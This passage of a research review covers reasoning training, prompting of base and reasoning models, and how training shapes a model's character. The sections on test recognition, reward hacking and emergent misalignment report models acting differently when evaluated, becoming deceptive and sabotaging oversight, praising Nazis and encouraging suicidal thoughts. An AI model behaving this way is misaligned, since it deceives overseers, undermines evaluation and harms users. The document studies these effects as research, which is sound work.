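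The results support a mixed account. On MATH-500, power sampling raised the score of Qwen3-4B-Base from 71.1% to 73.5%, but reasoning training raised it to 84.4%. On the 2024 AIME contest, power sampling scored 9.6%, ordinary sampling 10% and the trained model 23.1%. One likely reason for the gap between power sampling and reasoning training is that power sampling makes already probable answers more likely. This can help when the correct answer is the most probable one, but on the hardest problems it often isn't. The token limit of 8,192 may also have hurt, because the share of AIME responses with no final answer rose from 12% to 22%.

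Zhang and colleagues then looked for where in a response the gain arises. They ran the base model and its trained version side by side on 120 AIME problems. They sampled each token from the base model unless the two models' most likely next tokens differed, in which case they used the trained model's token. The trained model supplied only about 4% of the tokens, but the mixture recovered 90.5% of the gain.

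| Who chooses the tokens | Correct single answers (%) |
|---|---|
| Base model | 10.0 |
| Base model, after the forced opening "Alright" | 13.2 |
| Same opening; base model's own top token wherever the two disagree | 14.7 |
| Trained model's top token wherever the two disagree | 18.4 |
| Trained model throughout | 19.3 |

The forced opening recovers 35% of the gain, which is consistent with the earlier study of two-token cues, where some of the benefit came from starting the right kind of document. On these harder problems, though, more than half of the gain comes from later choices. Rules that inserted words such as "Wait" did not reproduce it. The base model evidently has most of the skill needed to write a good solution, but it makes wrong choices along the way that the trained model is better at avoiding. In responses of about 6,200 tokens, 4% amounts to some 250 choices, which could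 reflect a good deal of learned judgement.

The trained model's responses had also become less varied. Across 16 responses to a problem, the trained model used about 3 different openings, while the base model used nearly 16. When Zhang and colleagues drew 256 answers per problem, the mixture solved 67.5% of the problems and the trained model solved 61.4%. Even so, one sample is a poor measure of what the trained model can do on hard problems, because the model solved 19% of them on a single try and 40% within 16.

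### Problems that the starting model never solved

The case that reasoning training adds new abilities rests on problems where drawing more samples from the starting model does not help. *ProRL*, a 2025 paper by Liu and colleagues, argued that longer reinforcement learning can make such problems solvable. According to *RL Grokking Recipe* (Sun, Cao and colleagues, 2025), *ProRL*'s evidence came from tasks on which the starting model did badly, in particular a type of two-dimensional puzzle built from letters.

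ProRL v2, a later version, is among the 20 models in Yang's study. On physics at its training limit of 8,000 tokens, its whole gain came from finishing within the limit. But this result depends on Yang's measure of reach, which leaves out problems that the starting model never solved but on which it ran out of tokens in some tries. If those problems count as unsolved, the reach of ProRL v2 is 6.7 points.

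Sun and colleagues invented tasks to try to remove the doubt about what the model already knew. They adapted Manufactoria, a 2010 browser game in which players build factories that sort robots by the coloured marks on a tape, and gave it a new programming language that no model could have seen. In one family of tasks, the program must accept any tape that contains a given sequence of colours. Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 solved none of the 100 test problems in 128 tries each, so its average success rate was probably below 1 in 4,000. After training, it solved all 100.

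Ordinary reasoning training failed on these tasks because every answer scored zero, which left nothing to reinforce. Sun and colleagues therefore began by rewarding each program for the share of test cases it passed. The model then began to produce complete solutions, though in fewer than 1% of attempts. At that point they switched to rewarding only programs that passed every test. The success rate barely changed for about 450 steps, then rose abruptly to nearly 100%.

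This result is hard to explain as amplification of solutions the model was already writing, but it is limited evidence about base models. The starting model was an instruct model, which had already been through post-training. The model could also learn from the partial rewards which incomplete programs were closer to working, information that a check of the final answer alone would not provide. The trained skills carried over to harder tasks of the same kind and to new combinations, but mostly not to tasks that needed a different type of solution.

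Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026), in *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, also controlled the pretraining. They trained a small network from scratch on strings of symbols and the rules for rewriting them, such as a rule that contracts "dff" to "b". The pretraining text applied these rules only one at a time, in long chains. In the later training, the model had to contract a long string to one target symbol within 256 tokens, and a program rewarded it only if it ended on the right symbol in a well-formed chain. On the harder problems, applying one rule at a time takes more than 256 tokens.

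The pretrained model solved none of the problems at the two hardest levels in 1,024 tries each. After reinforcement learning, it could solve problems at those levels within 16 tries. Abdulsalam and colleagues knew every rule, so they could check each step to see how this happened. The model first got better at single contractions, then began to combine them, for example by contracting "bae" directly to "a", which takes two rules applied in sequence. By about iteration 12,500, these combined steps outnumbered the single ones. At the end of training, most of them reused combinations that had appeared earlier.

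Compared with GRPO, training the model to imitate its own successful answers improved it faster at first, but the gains then levelled off, and many of the model's shortcuts broke the rules. An answer can reach the right symbol despite an invalid step, and imitation trains the model to reproduce that step too. GRPO also trains on failed answers, so it tends to suppress steps that are more common in failed answers than in successful ones.

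Pretraining still had a large effect. When contractions rarely followed one another in the pretraining text, the combined steps never became established, even in a version of the text with just as many contractions overall. So the model built its new procedures from habits it learned in pretraining, and developed very little without them.

A second experiment repeated the test with Qwen3-4B on simplifying logic circuits. The model first learned by imitation what invented symbols meant and how to remove one gate at a time. On four levels of problems too long for that method, it rarely succeeded in 1,024 tries. After reinforcement learning, it solved 27, 20, 6 and 4 of the 40 problems at each level within 16 tries. It also learned to replace "X or (Y exclusive-or Y)" with "X", a shortcut that training had neither demonstrated nor required, and applied it correctly in 7 of 9 cases.

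The token limit again makes the gain harder to interpret. These problems are hard because the long solution does not fit within the limit, so a pretrained model with a higher limit might solve some of them the long way. Part of the gain could therefore count as what Yang calls finishing. But the combined steps are new in a way that shorter writing is not, because the pretraining text contained none of them. Both studies suggest that reinforcement learning can build procedures from simpler parts when the task requires it and the rewards can guide the model there. Ordinary mathematics training may seldom meet those conditions, which would explain why Yue and Yang found so little that was new.

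### Changes inside the network

Researchers also look for new abilities by studying a model's internal activity. Many of these studies use a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to describe the activity at one layer as a combination of a few "features" out of many thousands. Ideally, each feature corresponds to something a person can recognise, such as an arithmetic operator or the start of a new step. Researchers can also "steer" the model by adding a feature's pattern to its activity while it is writing.

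Venhoff and colleagues steered base models towards reasoning in 2025 and concluded, according to Zhang and colleagues, that reasoning models mainly learn when to use behaviours that base models already have. Du and colleagues reached a similar view by training a single autoencoder on the starting model and all its later checkpoints, so that each feature meant the same thing throughout. In Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, the changes were gradual, largest in the late layers and concentrated in about ten features. The features that grew stronger responded to operators, paragraph breaks and mathematical formatting. About 86% of the strengthening happened in the first 50 training steps.

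Du and colleagues estimate that steering the starting model, by adding the strengthened features to it, recovered about 80% of the gain from training. Most of that gain came from formatting. The training reward required the answer to be in a particular wrapper, and steering raised the score under that rule from 5% to 19%, slightly above the trained model's 17.5%. When the wrapper was ignored, the starting model scored 27.5%, the steered model 33% and the trained model 31%. These differences are small for a test of this size. In this case, the early training had mostly taught the model to put answers it could already compute into the required format.

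Another 2,000 training steps raised the lenient score to 41%. Du and colleagues also found a group of features on which the trained model's arithmetic depended. Removing them lowered its lenient score on GSM8K from 36% to 24%, but adding them to the base model recovered only 6 of the roughly 34 points gained through training. The trained model kept these features active throughout a solution, while in the base model they faded. The features therefore exist before training, but the ability to keep using them comes from training, and nobody has found a way to add that ability without it.

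*Reasoning or Pattern Exploitation?* (2026) tracks small instruct models as they learn tic-tac-toe. It finds that reinforcement learning mainly changed which features dominated in the middle layers, and neither added nor removed information about the game's concepts.

*Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* reports 13 features that emerged during the reasoning training of a 1.5-billion-parameter model. Their association with reasoning words was close to zero at the first few checkpoints and rose steadily afterwards. One feature responds to headings that divide a problem into parts, and another to the phrase "we can write" before a new equation. The paper concludes that training created these behaviours rather than merely amplifying existing ones.

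That conclusion goes beyond the measurements. The study compared late checkpoints with early ones from the same run, starting at step 2, not with the base model. The autoencoder came from the final trained model, so it was better suited to describing that model's activity. A feature's score can also rise because the model writes a certain phrase more often. This is a serious possibility for one of the 13 features, which responds to the sentence template that introduces a final boxed answer. A base model can already write that sentence, and training strongly encourages it.

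### What pass@k cannot show

Pass@k is a useful measure, but it makes an ability look like something a model either has or lacks. A language model gives every possible token some probability, and Yue and colleagues acknowledge that even random typing would eventually solve every problem. A claim that a model lacks a solution therefore means only that the solution did not turn up in a certain number of tries. A solution with a probability of 1 in 10,000 would usually be missed at k = 128 and found at k = 50,000.

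Pass@k also depends on the test conditions. A tight token limit cuts off solutions that the model could have finished, and an unhelpful prompt fails to elicit solutions that a different one would. In mathematics, a correct final answer may rest on bad reasoning, which can be found only by reading the solution. Two models with the same pass@k may solve a problem by different methods.

Reliability is hardest to distinguish from new ability on long tasks, which are the ones that matter for agents. If a base model gets each step of a 100-step task right 90% of the time, it will complete the whole task about 0.003% of the time, and its pass@128 will be about 0.3%. If training raises the success rate on each step to 99%, the model will complete the task 37% of the time. Measured by pass@k, it has gained an ability it almost entirely lacked, but it has learned no new steps, so the arguments for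 reuse and for novelty would both be partly right.

### From small open models to frontier runs

Nearly all of this evidence comes from models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters and fairly short training. The training run with the 13 emerging features lasted 58 steps, and Zhang and colleagues used a checkpoint from step 460. By comparison, reinforcement learning for Olmo 3.1 took roughly 150,000 processor-hours. Olmo's developer is a non-profit, and leading companies can afford far more computation, but they seldom publish figures that would allow a direct comparison.

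More training could lead a model to rely more on abilities it already has or to develop more new ones. A larger base model solves more problems at least occasionally, so reasoning training has more to amplify and may need to add less that is new. A longer run, though, gives a model more time to combine skills. In the experiment with symbol strings, the combined steps took over only after thousands of iterations. Similarly, Du and colleagues' extra 2,000 steps improved the answers as well as the formatting. Yue and colleagues limited their conclusion to the methods of the time, and named larger-scale training and many-step interaction with an environment as possible ways past the base model's limits.

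Yang, however, found almost no correlation (0.13) between the number of training steps and reach across the 20 models. The models also differed in data and method, so this comparison can't isolate the effect of a longer run. A better test would follow one long run from its true base model, use the same problems and a generous token limit at every checkpoint, and check by hand the solutions that appear late in the run.

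## Prompts and context as evidence about the situation

A formula makes the first intuition more precise. Let d stand for a kind of document, such as an exam paper or a study guide. A base model's predictions then behave roughly like this:

P(next text | prompt) = Σ P(d | prompt) · P(next text | d, prompt)

The probability of a continuation is a sum over all kinds of document. Each term multiplies the probability of one kind, given the prompt, by the probability of the continuation within a document of that kind. Suppose a bare question is equally likely to come from an exam paper, where another question follows, or from a study guide, where the answer follows. Adding a heading that is nine times as common in study guides raises the probability of a study guide from 50% to 90%. An answer is now the likely continuation, even though the heading contains no instruction to answer.

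People who prompt base models work mainly on the first factor. They choose an author who would know the answer and a genre in which it would appear, and add examples to rule out other readings. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) reproduces a standard example, in which a solved problem about tennis balls comes before an unsolved one about a cafeteria's apples. If the solved problem gives only its answer, the model will probably give only an answer too. If it shows the working, the model will likely begin with how many apples the cafeteria had originally. The same technique can turn a base model into a rough assistant. Marks and colleagues describe a 2021 prompt made up of fourteen conversations with a helpful assistant, followed by the user's request.

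A simpler alternative hypothesis is that a reasoning model follows the instruction, whatever kind of document the prompt resembles. If so, examples and scene-setting should matter only when they add information about the task that the instruction leaves out.

### Worked examples in reasoning models

DeepSeek trained R1-Zero, a forerunner of R1, directly from a base model, starting with a typical base-model prompt (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025). The template introduced a conversation between a user and an assistant who thinks before answering, inserted the problem, and stopped where the assistant's reply would begin. It contained no worked examples, and R1-Zero trained with it for 10,400 steps. *DeepSeek-R1* also reports that examples in the prompt consistently lowered the finished R1's performance, and advises users to describe the problem directly and specify the output format.

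One possible explanation is that the usual examples were written for weaker models and hold stronger ones back. Wang, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *From Harm to Help*, tested this with long solutions written by R1. For each test question, they retrieved the most similar solved problems from a collection of 114,000 and added them to the prompts of five reasoning models. On the 2025 AIME contest, one example lowered accuracy by roughly 6 to 16 percentage points, and three lowered it by up to 35. On GPQA Diamond, which contains difficult science questions, accuracy fell by 1 to 5 points with one example and 4 to 8 with three. AIME has only 30 problems a year, so the individual figures are imprecise, but every model did worse on both tests. Two of the models had learned to reason by imitating R1, so the style of the examples was familiar to them.

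Part of the damage came from the model copying from the examples. One example split the digits 1 to 8 into two groups with sums of around 18. The test question asked about numbers made from the same digits that are divisible by 22, and the model reused the two groups and their sums. Both sums do have to be 18 in that problem, but this follows from the rule for divisibility by 11, which the model had skipped. In another case, the question ruled out any occupied chair with two occupied neighbours, but the model wrongly applied the example's stricter rule against adjacent pairs.

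The copying fits the first intuition quite well. When a document has a solved problem followed by a very similar one, the second solution probably resembles the first. GPT-3 made a similar mistake in Reynolds and McDonell's translation test, when it continued the example and the new sentence as if they were one story. So examples can hurt a reasoning model because it still treats them as evidence about what comes next.

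Wang, Liang and colleagues also found a way to make the examples useful. The model first compares the example problem with the new one in writing and notes which techniques carry over. It then reasons about the new problem without seeing the example's solution. With this method and an added round of self-correction, a 7-billion-parameter model scored 12 points higher on AIME than it did with no example. Some of that gain may come from the self-correction, but the result suggests that a reasoning model gets more from an example when told to analyse it than when left to continue the pattern.

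Examples had already become less useful in ordinary instruction-tuned models, before reasoning training. *Revisiting Chain-of-Thought Prompting* (Cheng, Pan and colleagues, 2025) found that Qwen2.5 scored highest on GSM8K without examples, once a grading error was corrected. The grading program had taken the last number in each response as the answer, but without examples the models often put the answer in a box and then wrote more. This error had made eight worked examples appear to help. With the 72-billion-parameter version, replacing half the tokens in the examples with "XXX" reduced accuracy little or not at all. Older models such as LLaMA2-7B solved more problems when given examples. These results, together with those for Olmo-3-7B, the base model that did no better with four examples than with a plain instruction, suggest that examples matter less once a model can produce good working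 unaided.

For some tasks, though, examples still help reasoning models a lot. In *Explainable Sentiment Analysis with DeepSeek-R1*, Huang and Wang (2025) asked R1 to sort Amazon reviews into five classes, from strongly negative to strongly positive.

| Examples in the prompt | DeepSeek-R1, % correct | GPT-4o, % correct |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 76.8 | 71.3 |
| 5 | 81.1 | 68.8 |
| 10 | 79.7 | 70.2 |
| 20 | 84.4 | 78.0 |
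| 30 | 91.3 | 79.5 |
| 40 | 86.6 | 86.6 |
| 50 | 82.6 | 81.7 |

R1's largest gain was about 14 points, close to GPT-4o's 15, so "consistently" in DeepSeek's report is too strong as a general rule. The test set had about 550 reviews, and Huang and Wang drew the examples with a single random seed, so the exact peak at 30 may be an accident. The examples probably helped because the boundary between "positive" and "strongly positive" is a convention of the people who labelled the reviews, which a model can learn from examples but can't work out by reasoning alone. The rival view fits this result as well as the intuition does, because the examples here supply part of the instruction.

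### What developers now recommend

Developers give conflicting advice about examples. OpenAI's *Reasoning best practices*, written for its o-series models, recommends trying a prompt without examples first. The programmer Simon Willison found this striking because giving examples is the most powerful prompting technique he knows. Google's *Prompt design strategies*, which compares language models to "an advanced auto completion tool", recommends always including examples. OpenAI's guide also recommends leaving out "think step by step", once a standard phrase for base models, because the o-series models already reason and the phrase can make them perform worse.

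Anthropic's *Prompting best practices*, which covers models up to Claude Fable 5.2, recommends examples mainly for controlling format, tone and structure. It warns that examples that are too similar can teach unintended patterns, and suggests that removing formatting marks from a prompt may reduce them in the output. The same advice would apply to a base model, and it implies that a prompt's appearance still has some influence on the output. Most of Anthropic's other advice would also work for briefing a new colleague. For example, a developer who wants no ellipses should explain that a speech program will read the text aloud. That explanation is also evidence about the situation, but it concerns the user's needs much more than the kind of document the prompt belongs to.

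The most direct way to steer a base model was to write the beginning of its response. Marks and colleagues show that this can also strongly affect an assistant that reasons. They asked Claude Opus 4 what made it different from other assistants, and began its reasoning with a remark about not revealing "my secret goal of". The model continued with "making paperclips", the stock example of a dangerous AI's goal. Its training probably never rewarded an interest in paperclips, but stories about AI make them a likely way to finish the sentence.

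Anthropic has since removed this option from Claude 4.6 and later models, which return an error if a request supplies the start of the final response. Anthropic says most uses no longer need it. Researchers therefore can't try a cue like Olmo's "Okay" on these models through Anthropic's interface. Sampling settings have also become less useful. Google's *Gemini 3 prompting guide* strongly recommends leaving the temperature at 1.0, because lower values can cause repetition or worse results.

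### Roles and personas

Telling a model who it is remains standard practice. Anthropic says that even one sentence about the model's role makes a difference. OpenAI's *Prompt engineering* suggests opening a developer's instructions by describing the assistant's identity, and its sample prompt for building a website starts by calling the model a "world class web developer". This is much like the old trick of asking GPT how a super-smart AI would answer. Neither company gives measurements of the effect, and the website prompt also contains detailed working instructions that could explain good results.

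A role prompt usually changes a chat model less than it would a base model. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) studied how three open models, Gemma 2, Qwen 3 and Llama 3.3, take on roles. When the prompt assigned a role such as lawyer or debugger and the user asked who was speaking, the models typically accepted the role but still identified themselves as AI. For example, one response offered legal advice as a language model. Nothing in a lawyer's letter would lead a base model continuing it to mention AI.

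Lu and colleagues then looked for the direction in each model's internal activity that separates its default Assistant from the other characters it can play. Pushing the activity slightly away from the Assistant made the models more likely to take on a role completely. Pushing it further often produced a mystical or theatrical style, whatever role the prompt had named. The prompt therefore influences which character the model plays, but so does a strong default toward the Assistant. Only Qwen 3 belongs to a family of reasoning models, so the study is better evidence of how post-training affects roles than of what reasoning training adds.

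*Inside you are many wolves* (Murthy, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) provides some evidence on that second question. In its test, someone has baked a cake that deserves, for example, two stars, and asks how it tasted. The model chooses among eight replies, such as "terrible" or "not amazing". From these choices, Murthy and colleagues estimated how much weight the speaker gives to seeming informative rather than kind, on a scale from 0 (kind) to 1 (informative). People told to be informative scored 0.49, and people told to be kind scored 0.37. Reasoning versions of Claude, Gemini and GPT scored about 0.2 higher than versions without reasoning, a larger gap than the 0.12 between the two groups of people.

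The estimate averages over three versions of the prompt, which cast the model as an assistant, as an agent acting for itself, or as a judge of what a third person would say. If the prompt alone determined the speaker, changing the model should make little difference, especially when the question is about somebody else. But the models compared also come from different generations, such as Claude 3.5 and 3.7, so reasoning training may not be the cause of any difference.

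### Completions outside the chat format

Without the markers that chat software puts around each message, a post-trained model often behaves like a base model. Marks and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 the text "Please write me a poem about cats" without these markers. The model treated the request as text inside a Jupyter notebook, a file that combines code with notes. It added a closing quotation mark and continued with the notebook's technical details, including the Python version number. Opus 4.6 can write a poem about cats, so it evidently doesn't carry out instructions wherever it finds them.

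This result clearly supports the intuition, but its scope is limited. Post-training consists almost entirely of conversations in the chat format, so it may not have changed the model's behaviour elsewhere. The result therefore provides little evidence about how the model behaves in conversations, where nearly all use takes place.

A second example from Marks and colleagues is more telling because it happened inside the chat format. A user's message contained only "{prompt}". Programmers use curly brackets like these to mark where a program will insert text, and Anthropic's chat format also appears in programs that call its models. The same characters could therefore come from a real conversation or from code. Claude Opus 4.5 continued the text as code, writing many lines of a script for Anthropic's service.

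The chat markers make a conversation with the Assistant by far the most probable kind of document, so only unusual evidence can outweigh them. An ordinary request with a few stylistic hints is not enough. That would explain why base-model prompting habits seem useless in daily work with chat models but matter when a prompt is malformed.

### The coin-flip experiment

If a post-trained model merely predicted text outside the Assistant's turn, its preferences about tasks should not affect those predictions. Marks and colleagues tested this with a message in which a user offers two tasks and flips a coin to choose between them. Heads meant calculating the probability of rolling a 7 with two dice, and tails meant writing a program to poison a city's water supply as harmfully as possible. The message broke off just before the result, so Claude Sonnet 4.5 had to continue the user's words. It gave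 "heads" a probability of 88% and "tails" 1%.

The effect also appeared with other pairs of tasks. Pairing each of five tasks that Sonnet 4.5 prefers with each of five that it avoids, and swapping which outcome led to which task, gave 50 versions of the message. Across these versions, Sonnet 4.5 consistently favoured the outcome that led to the preferred task. The base model from which Anthropic made it typically gave each outcome a probability near 50%, which is correct for a fair coin.

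Post-training had therefore changed predictions about a user's words, which the Assistant doesn't write. Marks and colleagues give three possible explanations:

- The network itself has acquired preferences like the Assistant's.
- It has learned to predict situations that turn out as the Assistant would like.
- The Assistant's traits have leaked into everything the network writes, including other speakers.

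A narrower explanation would also fit the poisoned water example. Sonnet 4.5 may have learned to avoid text that leads towards serious harm, no matter who is writing it. When given the opening of a numbered recipe for anthrax outside the chat format, it changed the subject every time. Repeating the coin flip with dull but harmless tasks would help distinguish this from a general preference.

On any of these accounts, the first intuition needs correcting, because the continuation no longer depends only on what the preceding text makes likely. The experiment is also hard to repeat on some other leading models. It requires a model that will continue the user's turn and, ideally, direct access to its token probabilities. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6.2* lists token probabilities and the temperature setting among the options that developers must leave out. Open models allow developers to continue the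 user's turn and see the token probabilities.

### Agents and their transcripts

An agent soon produces most of its own context. A 300-token instruction is only 0.3% of a 100,000-token transcript, and the rest is largely tool output and the agent's earlier messages and actions. If context is evidence about the situation, later steps should resemble earlier ones in style and quality, because the same author is presumably still writing. The model should also sometimes fill gaps with details that would be true of a person when the transcript reads like the record of a person's job.

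Some examples fit the second prediction. According to Marks and colleagues, OpenAI's reasoning model o3 has claimed that it ran code on its own MacBook Pro, and has blamed an error on miscopying a number that its screen had wrapped onto a second line. A Claude model running a vending-machine business told a customer that it would deliver products in person, wearing "a navy blue blazer with a red tie". Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes expressed panic while playing Pokémon, and its reasoning and decisions seemed to get worse when it did.

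Each slip suits the model's role. A programmer might well have a laptop, and a shop manager might wear a blazer, but a model that only carried out its instructions would have no reason to mention either. The panic is even harder to explain by reward, because the model played worse while panicking. The laptop is weaker evidence, since training might reward a claim to have run the code because it makes the answer look checked. All three are also anecdotes that people collected because they were strange, and nobody predicted which human details would appear. They show that agents can slip in this way, but not how often.

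The first prediction, that the model's output will be consistent with the transcript, has mixed support. OpenAI warns that during longer tasks GPT-6.2 can carry shorthand from its reasoning, or from other agents, into its final answer. It suggests telling the model to write the answer afresh for a reader who has seen none of the earlier work. The carried-over shorthand is what one would expect if recent context sets the style of what the model writes next.

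Reasoning training also works against consistency, because it rewards a model for noticing its mistakes and changing course. Sometimes a model contradicts its context for no good reason. When asked whether 3 + 5 = 8, Claude Haiku 4.5 correctly reasoned that it does, but began its answer by calling the sum incorrect, then apologised and reversed itself. Marks and colleagues suspect the cause was a strong habit of answering "No" to simple yes-or-no questions about arithmetic. If so, a trained habit briefly outweighed clear evidence in the context.

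How far a model drifts from its usual character seems to depend on what the context contains. Lu and colleagues measured how far their models' internal activity was from that of the default Assistant over many conversations. Coding and other well-defined tasks kept the models close to the default, while emotional disclosures and requests that the model reflect on its own workings moved them away. In one conversation with a simulated user in distress, Llama 3.3 70B drifted until it encouraged suicidal thoughts. Keeping its activity within the normal range reduced the harm.

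By extension, a coding agent should stay in character over a long run better than an agent that deals with upset customers. But the evidence comes from conversations, and an agent might behave differently over several hundred tool calls. A more direct test would give agents the same faulty program and instructions and vary only the earlier transcript, so that the previous steps look careful in one version and careless in the other. If the intuition holds, agents should continue the carelessness. The simpler rival explanation is enough if they work equally well in both versions.

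### Recognising a test

Safety researchers often put agents in invented situations, such as a company whose emails reveal an easy way to cheat. The results are misleading if the agent recognises the test and behaves better than it otherwise would.

On the first intuition, this recognition is an ordinary case of working out what kind of text this is. The web pages in a recent training corpus include published safety tests and discussions of them, so "safety test" is one of the kinds of document in the formula. Several clues can together make a test likely even if none would be enough alone. Suppose 1 in 100 such transcripts is a test, and an agent comes across three independent clues, such as a placeholder name, a suspiciously tidy set of files and a very convenient email. If each clue is five times as common in tests as in real work, the odds of a test rise from 1:99 to about 1.26:1, and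 the probability rises from 1% to 56%.

The rival explanation is that training rewards noticing tests. In reasoning and agent training, a model that works out what the automatic check will measure can earn more reward. The two explanations predict different things:

| | Recognition comes from reading | Recognition comes from reward |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | Already continues some test transcripts with a remark that this looks like a test | Seldom does so |
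| During reinforcement learning | Changes little | Rises steadily |
| Main trigger | Resemblance to published tests | Signs that something will check the result |
| More realistic details | Lower the rate | Make little difference if the check is still apparent |

Both could be true at once, with pretraining supplying the ability to recognise a test and reward making the model use it more.

In one experiment, documents alone taught a model to act differently when it recognised a test, without any reward for noticing tests. Marks and colleagues recount that Hua and colleagues trained the model Llama Nemotron in 2025 on documents stating that it adds type hints (optional labels in Python code) only during evaluations. The model then added them when told in a prompt that it was being evaluated, and also when it could infer this from the context. But Hua and colleagues created the link between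 tests and type hints on purpose, so the experiment does not show where recognition comes from in models without this training.

The measured rate at which models recognize tests also depends on the method. Counting the transcripts in which a model's reasoning mentions a test underestimates the rate if the model can act on a suspicion without writing it down. Asking the model directly may overestimate it, because the question suggests that the transcript could be a test.

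## What training examples teach a model about its character

The second intuition is that training examples are evidence about who is speaking, much as a prompt is evidence about what kind of document it belongs to. Marks and colleagues turn this into a rule in their persona selection model. Training on a response y to a prompt x should make the Assistant more like the sort of character who would give that response to that prompt, even in conversations unrelated to x.

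The rule is based on the idea that post-training selects and refines a character learned in pretraining. A simpler account is that training strengthens the rewarded behaviour and closely related behaviours, and little else. The predictions of the two accounts differ most clearly when training teaches a narrow habit that would be a sign of bad character in a person.

### A worked example

Marks and colleagues compare training to Bayesian updating, the standard rule for revising probabilities in the light of evidence. Suppose the Assistant is well-meaning with a probability of 99% and malicious with a probability of 1%. Suppose also that a malicious assistant is ten times as likely as a well-meaning one to write insecure code that nobody asked for. Then

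odds of malice after n examples = (1/99) × 10ⁿ

If an example of insecure code is 10 times as likely to come from a malicious assistant as from a well-meaning one, the first example raises the probability of malice from 1% to about 9%, and a second raises it to about 50%. If the prompt asks for insecure code, a well-meaning assistant would write it too, so the factor of 10 falls to about 1 and the probability stays near 1% however many examples follow.

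Malice is only one explanation for insecure code. The programmer might also be careless or find sabotage funny. A full calculation would divide the probability among all these characters, and the model's behaviour in new settings would depend on which of them gained the most probability. A merely careless Assistant, for instance, would write bad code but have no reason to praise dictators.

The calculation is a model of training, and nobody has shown that networks carry it out. In the strict version, further training only updates the base model's beliefs about the speaker. Marks and colleagues consider this version somewhat too strong, partly because of results like the coin-flip experiment.

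### Emergent misalignment

The best-known evidence for the rule is emergent misalignment, in which training a model on a narrow kind of bad behaviour makes it behave badly in general. Betley and colleagues discovered it in early 2025. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) describes the original experiment. The training data paired requests for Python code with responses containing security flaws that the user had not asked for and the response did not mention. After finetuning (a short round of further training) on 6,000 such examples, GPT-4o sometimes praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to code.

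Betley and colleagues also trained models on two control datasets. One had secure code in the responses. The other kept the insecure code, but users asked for it for a legitimate purpose such as teaching. Neither control model became broadly misaligned in the original tests. The second result counts against the simpler rival, because that model learned to write the same code as the model that did become misaligned. On the persona account, the second control corresponds to the factor of about 1 in the calculation.

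*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025) reports that OpenAI researchers found the same effect with bad advice. They had GPT-4o write 6,000 questions in each of eight fields, including health, law and car maintenance, each with a correct answer, an obviously wrong one and a subtly wrong one. Training GPT-4o on wrong answers in any of the fields made it broadly misaligned, while training it on correct answers did not. When asked for ways to make money quickly, the model trained on bad advice about cars listed robbing a bank first.

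The obviously wrong answers were often cartoonish, such as advice never to see a doctor, and models trained on them gave more satirical or absurd responses. Models trained on the subtly wrong answers were slightly more misaligned. These results would make sense if cartoonish errors suggest a character who is joking and plausible errors suggest one who is deceptive. However, the comparison of satirical responses used only one training run per dataset.

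Other cases are harder to predict from the rule. Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, trained GPT-4.1 to express unusual but harmless tastes, such as a fondness for out-of-tune recorder solos. This made the model somewhat misaligned, but training on popular tastes did not. In hindsight, the examples may have suggested a provocateur, but someone applying the rule beforehand could just as well have expected a harmless eccentric.

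The speed of recovery also shows a limit of the Bayesian comparison. Wang and colleagues took a model that had become misaligned after training on 6,000 examples of insecure code and trained it on secure code. About 120 examples removed almost all the misalignment they could measure. Correct health advice worked nearly as well. The order of the evidence makes no difference in Bayesian updating, so 120 good examples should not cancel 6,000 bad ones unless each good example is far more informative. In training, the most recent examples can matter much more than earlier ones.

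### Reinforcement learning on a reasoning model

In the experiments above, models imitated bad responses written in advance. Wang and colleagues also ran reinforcement learning on o3-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model, with a grader that rewarded either insecure code or inaccurate answers about health, law or car maintenance. For comparison, another grader rewarded accurate answers. The models rewarded for bad answers became increasingly misaligned on unrelated questions. They also became less coherent, so the team tested the latest version of each that stayed below a set limit on incoherent responses.

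This result matters for the question of transfer because a score contains much less information than a written example. The grader gave o3-mini no examples of how a malicious character talks, but training still produced one. Wang and colleagues suggest that the model may already have had an internal representation of such a character, which would have made it easy for training to bring out.

The chains of thought partly support this explanation. The original o3-mini often referred to its role as ChatGPT when deciding how to respond. After training on bad answers, it sometimes referred to a different character, such as a "bad boy" persona or "AntiGPT". The misalignment was also stronger in a version of o3-mini without safety training, whereas safety training had made little difference in the imitation experiments. Wang and colleagues suspect that a model's initial character matters more when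 it learns from its own outputs. If so, the second intuition could be more important for reasoning models than for models that learn by imitation.

However, ordinary reasoning training doesn't reward answers for being wrong. A more realistic risk is reward hacking, where the model gets a high score by cheating. When Wang and colleagues trained a model to cheat on real coding tasks, its score on their main misalignment test stayed at 0%, but it became more deceptive and more likely to sabotage oversight. Deception and sabotage could count as similar to cheating, so the simpler explanation fits this result about as well as the persona account does.

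In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), MacDiarmid and other Anthropic researchers found emergent misalignment in a setting closer to real development, with models that write out their reasoning during reinforcement learning. According to Dubiński and colleagues, the Anthropic team substantially reduced the misalignment by changing the training prompts to present reward hacking as acceptable. The persona account predicts this reduction, because cheating with permission is weak evidence about a character. The simpler rival account does not obviously predict it.

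### Rewording the training prompt

In inoculation prompting, developers add an instruction to the training prompts that makes an unwanted behaviour expected, then leave it out when people use the model. In Tan and colleagues' simplest demonstration, the training data consisted of mathematics questions with answers in Spanish and in capital letters. GPT-4.1 normally learned both habits. When every training prompt included "You always speak in Spanish", the model afterwards answered in English but still often used capitals.

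They then added "You are a malicious, evil assistant" to training data that normally causes emergent misalignment. This greatly reduced the misalignment from insecure code, reward hacking and unusual tastes, although the models still learned each narrow behaviour.

The effect of the extra sentence seems to depend on what it says. If the network had simply tied its bad behaviour to the sentence, so that removing the sentence switched the behaviour off, any distinctive sentence should work. Tan and colleagues tried a placebo that resembled a successful prompt but did not mention flaws in the code, and it failed to prevent misalignment. Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), in a second paper called *Inoculation Prompting*, found that the prompts that worked best were those that most strongly brought out the unwanted behaviour before training. In another experiment by Tan and colleagues, a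 prompt that relied on an invented fact worked only after the model had learned the fact.

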